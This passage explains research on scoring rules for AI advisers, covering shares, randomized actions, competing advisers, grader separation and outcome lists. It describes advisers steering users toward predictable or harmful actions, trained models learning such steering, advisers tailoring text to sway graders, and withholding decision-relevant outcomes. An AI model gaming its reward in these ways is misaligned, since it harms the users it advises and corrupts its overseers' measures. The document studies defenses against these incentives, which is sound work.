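If passing the exam is worth 1 and failing 0, the Brier score and the sale of shares rank the possible recommendations quite differently:

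| Recommended course | True pass rate | Predicted pass rate | Expected Brier score | Expected score from shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.245 |
| A | 70% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Third course | 10% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.005 |

Only the shares make it most profitable to recommend course A and predict its pass rate correctly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from degenerate cases, every proper decision scoring rule amounts to some way of giving or selling shares. The number of shares can never be negative, because an adviser who could bet against the user would profit from recommending something harmful. The same restriction generally applies when a user consults several advisers. It makes a decision market very different from a stock market, where a trader who spots an overvalued company can make money by betting that its price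 will fall.

Shares also divide credit among advisers crudely. An adviser whose information changes the decision may earn no more than one whose information doesn't, if both expect the same final result. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying advisers according to how valuable their information is likely to be, which the user would have to estimate before hearing it.

### Trying every action sometimes

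Chen and colleagues show how a user can get honest predictions about every action, including the ones that look bad. The user picks an action at random, giving each one a nonzero probability, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the chosen action. An evaluator can apply the same inverse-probability weighting to records of past decisions.

Suppose the student takes the most promising of the three courses with 90% probability and each of the others with 5% probability. The prediction for course B is tested only one time in 20, but its score counts 20 times as much when it is. An honest adviser expects a score of 0.58 + 0.50 + 0.82, or 1.90, whichever course looks most promising, so it gains nothing by steering her.

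Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question that the teaching assistant never marks. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for correspondingly more, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

The user must sometimes take an action she knows to be bad. The student's chance of passing falls from 70% to 66%, because one time in 20 she takes the course that 90% of students fail. If she cuts the chance of each inferior course to 0.5%, her chance of passing falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but each score from one of those courses then counts 200 times, so the evaluator needs many more users to average out the luck.

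Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Jill, the physician with one safe drug and two that might kill her patient, could not choose a drug at random, but unless she does, the predictions about the drugs she never gives go untested. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes forecasts that are correct about what people observe from forecasts that are also correct about what would have happened under other actions. An adviser can earn the top score for the observed results and still be wrong about every action that nobody took.

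### Advisers who compete

Hudson solves this by having two advisers predict the result of every action. The user takes the action with the most favourable prediction from either adviser. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy on that action minus the other's, so one can gain only what the other loses.

Suppose both advisers know the true pass rates of the three courses. If both are honest, the student takes course A and both score zero. Steering her to the third course would gain them nothing, since both would predict its result equally well and the difference would still be zero. Lying also costs an adviser whose rival is honest:

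| One adviser's lie | Course the student takes | Liar's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Course A has a 20% pass rate | A, because the other adviser says 70% | 0.08 − 0.58 = −0.50 |
| The third course has a 90% pass rate | The third course | −0.46 − 0.82 = −1.28 |

The second lie would hurt the student, but the adviser has no reason to tell it. Hudson proves that when advisers play their best responses to each other, the user takes the best action and hears an honest prediction about it. Among rules that treat all advisers, actions and outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form achieve that, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

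Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the simulated user towards predictable actions. Their predictions for the chosen action improved, but those across all actions got worse, and the user's utility stopped rising. With competition, accuracy and utility both kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Hudson designed the training to take account of how predictions changed the user's choice, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would produce steering.

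The proof assumes that both advisers have the same information. If one mistakenly believes that the third course has a 90% pass rate, the user will act on that mistake, because she goes by the more favourable prediction. Two copies of the same model come closer to having the same information, but they also tend to share false beliefs. Competition can make them report what they believe, but if both wrongly think that course B is the best, they will both say so and neither will lose any points.

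### Keeping advice away from its own grade

These rules assume that once the user has acted, the adviser can't affect how anyone records the result. This holds when an exam board marks papers without seeing the advice. It may fail when a language model reads the advice before grading the result, or when the user grades the result herself and her opinion depends on what the assistant told her to expect.

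Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes that an adviser's words may influence the user's decision but must not influence the label, the recorded result or grade that determines the adviser's score. For example, a company choosing a contractor to move its computer systems should read the contractor's plan before deciding. It should later judge the work by hidden tests and independent audits instead of the contractor's own summary.

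Complete separation is often impractical, so Della Penna calculates how much influence a scoring system can tolerate. Honest advice remains the adviser's best choice if

margin > decision interest + 2 × label sensitivity × leakage

The *margin* is the smallest amount of expected pay an adviser would lose by giving dishonest advice if it couldn't influence the label. The *decision interest* is the most the adviser could gain outside the scoring system by steering the user, such as a sales commission. If the payment is bounded, we can take the *label sensitivity* to be the gap between the highest and lowest payment. *Leakage* is the most that the probability of any set of grades can differ between the actual grader and an ideal one that the adviser can't influence.

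Leakage includes any standing bias of the grader, such as a bias toward confident language, because an adviser can tailor its writing to that bias. Leakage counts twice in the formula because it can lower the reward for honest advice and raise the reward for dishonest advice at the same time.

Suppose the payment runs from $0 to $10, honest advice has a margin of $2, and a commission gives the adviser a decision interest of $1. The table shows whether the condition holds, and what happens if the user doubles every payment while the commission stays the same:

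| Leakage | Original payments | Doubled payments |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2 > $1.80, holds | $4 > $2.60, holds |
| 6% | $2 < $2.20, fails | $4 > $3.40, holds |
| 12% | $2 < $3.40, fails | $4 < $5.80, fails |

Higher payments can outweigh a commission, but they can't make up for a grader that the adviser influences too much, because they also raise the reward for manipulation. At 12% leakage, no multiple of the payments would be enough. Where the condition fails, the adviser may still be honest but is not guaranteed to be.

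Random audits can reduce leakage enough to meet the condition. If the user replaces the ordinary grade with an independent one in a random share of cases, leakage falls by that same share. In the example with 12% leakage and the original payments, auditing just over 58% of cases would bring leakage below the 5% that the condition allows. The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases the user audits.

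An evaluator can test for leakage by changing or removing the adviser's text, keeping the decision and other evidence the same, and checking whether the grades change. This test can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because untested wording might still sway the grader. The safest method is to build a grader that never receives the text.

Della Penna's results are mathematical, and the experiments suggested for testing them on real language models have not yet been done. Separation also does not solve the problem of the untaken actions, so the user still needs shares, a lottery or competing advisers. The grader can also be wrong even if nobody influences it.

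### Choosing which outcomes to predict

An adviser can predict every listed outcome honestly and still mislead the user if the list is badly chosen. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a manager deciding whether to update a software system:

| Outcome | Worth to the manager | Probability with the old system | Probability with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
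| Exceeds the target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets the target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

With all four outcomes listed, the old system has an expected value of 7.60 and the update 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. Merging the two successful outcomes doesn't change that choice. But if the adviser also merges the two kinds of failure, and the manager assumes both are equally likely, the old system appears worth 7.40 and the update 7.75. The manager then chooses the update without learning that it quadruples the risk of a major failure.

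Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single adviser provide the shortest list that contains everything relevant. Sometimes the shortest possible list is enough, so it must earn the top score. The adviser could then always give that list, and the user wouldn't know when something was missing.

With two advisers, it becomes possible to give the first an incentive to include every distinction that could change the user's decision. The first adviser lists possible outcomes, and the second may divide them more finely. Both have an incentive to keep the list short, but if the division changes the decision, the second adviser gets a bonus and the first is penalized. In another version, the first adviser can avoid the penalty by adding a further detail that changes the decision back. This discourages the second adviser from raising a detail that would only mislead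 the user.

The researchers tried this with computer code. Claude Opus 5 saw two solutions to a programming problem and proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5, which saw only the tests, choose the better solution. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strongly insisting on brevity cut this to just under two, but Sonnet then chose less accurately. Describing the two-adviser scoring in the instructions led to better choices with fewer tests than the ordinary requests did.

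They also trained eight open models with these rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and accuracy dropped significantly in only one of them. The results are promising for advice where a user could overlook a decisive detail, but a programming test gives an answer in seconds, and nobody can check that quickly whether a list of the possible consequences of a career change is complete.

### Applying the rules to an assistant with many users

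To score an assistant this way, its operator would need to record each recommendation and prediction before the user acts, then collect the outcome from a source the assistant can't influence. If the method uses shares, the operator would also need to know what the outcome was worth to the user. If it uses a lottery, the operator would need to know the probability of each action.

The theory assumes that users follow the advice, although many don't. If the operator scores the assistant only on users who follow its advice, the assistant could do well by recommending plans so demanding that only the most determined people attempt them. The operator can avoid this by giving the assistant a share in the result of everyone it advises. The assistant then has to consider what each user will do, as an adviser to Professor Procrastinate would.

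Even then, an assistant might get a high total score only because its users were well prepared. A scoring rule can give an assistant a reason to offer its best advice, but finding out which of two assistants gives better advice still takes a randomised trial.

The rules are also designed for an adviser that maximises its expected score. Developers can train a model with the score as its reward, but the model may not pursue that score in every new situation. Hudson's simulation is some evidence that the incentives carry over to training, though the simulation is far simpler than a conversation about someone's career.

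Giving the assistant shares in the user's outcome works only if someone can observe how well things turned out for the user. If the operator uses the user's own rating or an early result instead, the assistant in effect owns shares in that measure and gains from raising it, whether or not the user benefits. Hudson also warns that an outcome can change what the user values. Someone who takes a demanding job may come to care more about status, and then judge the advice by a standard she didn't have when she asked for it.

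Lotteries and competing advisers require less information, because the user can apply her own preferences to the predictions. An accountant thinking of becoming a nurse could ask for predictions of her future pay, working hours and chance of finishing the training, then decide how much each matters. Someone would still have to record those results years later. If she wants work that feels worthwhile, the only record may be her own opinion, which the assistant's advice may have shaped.
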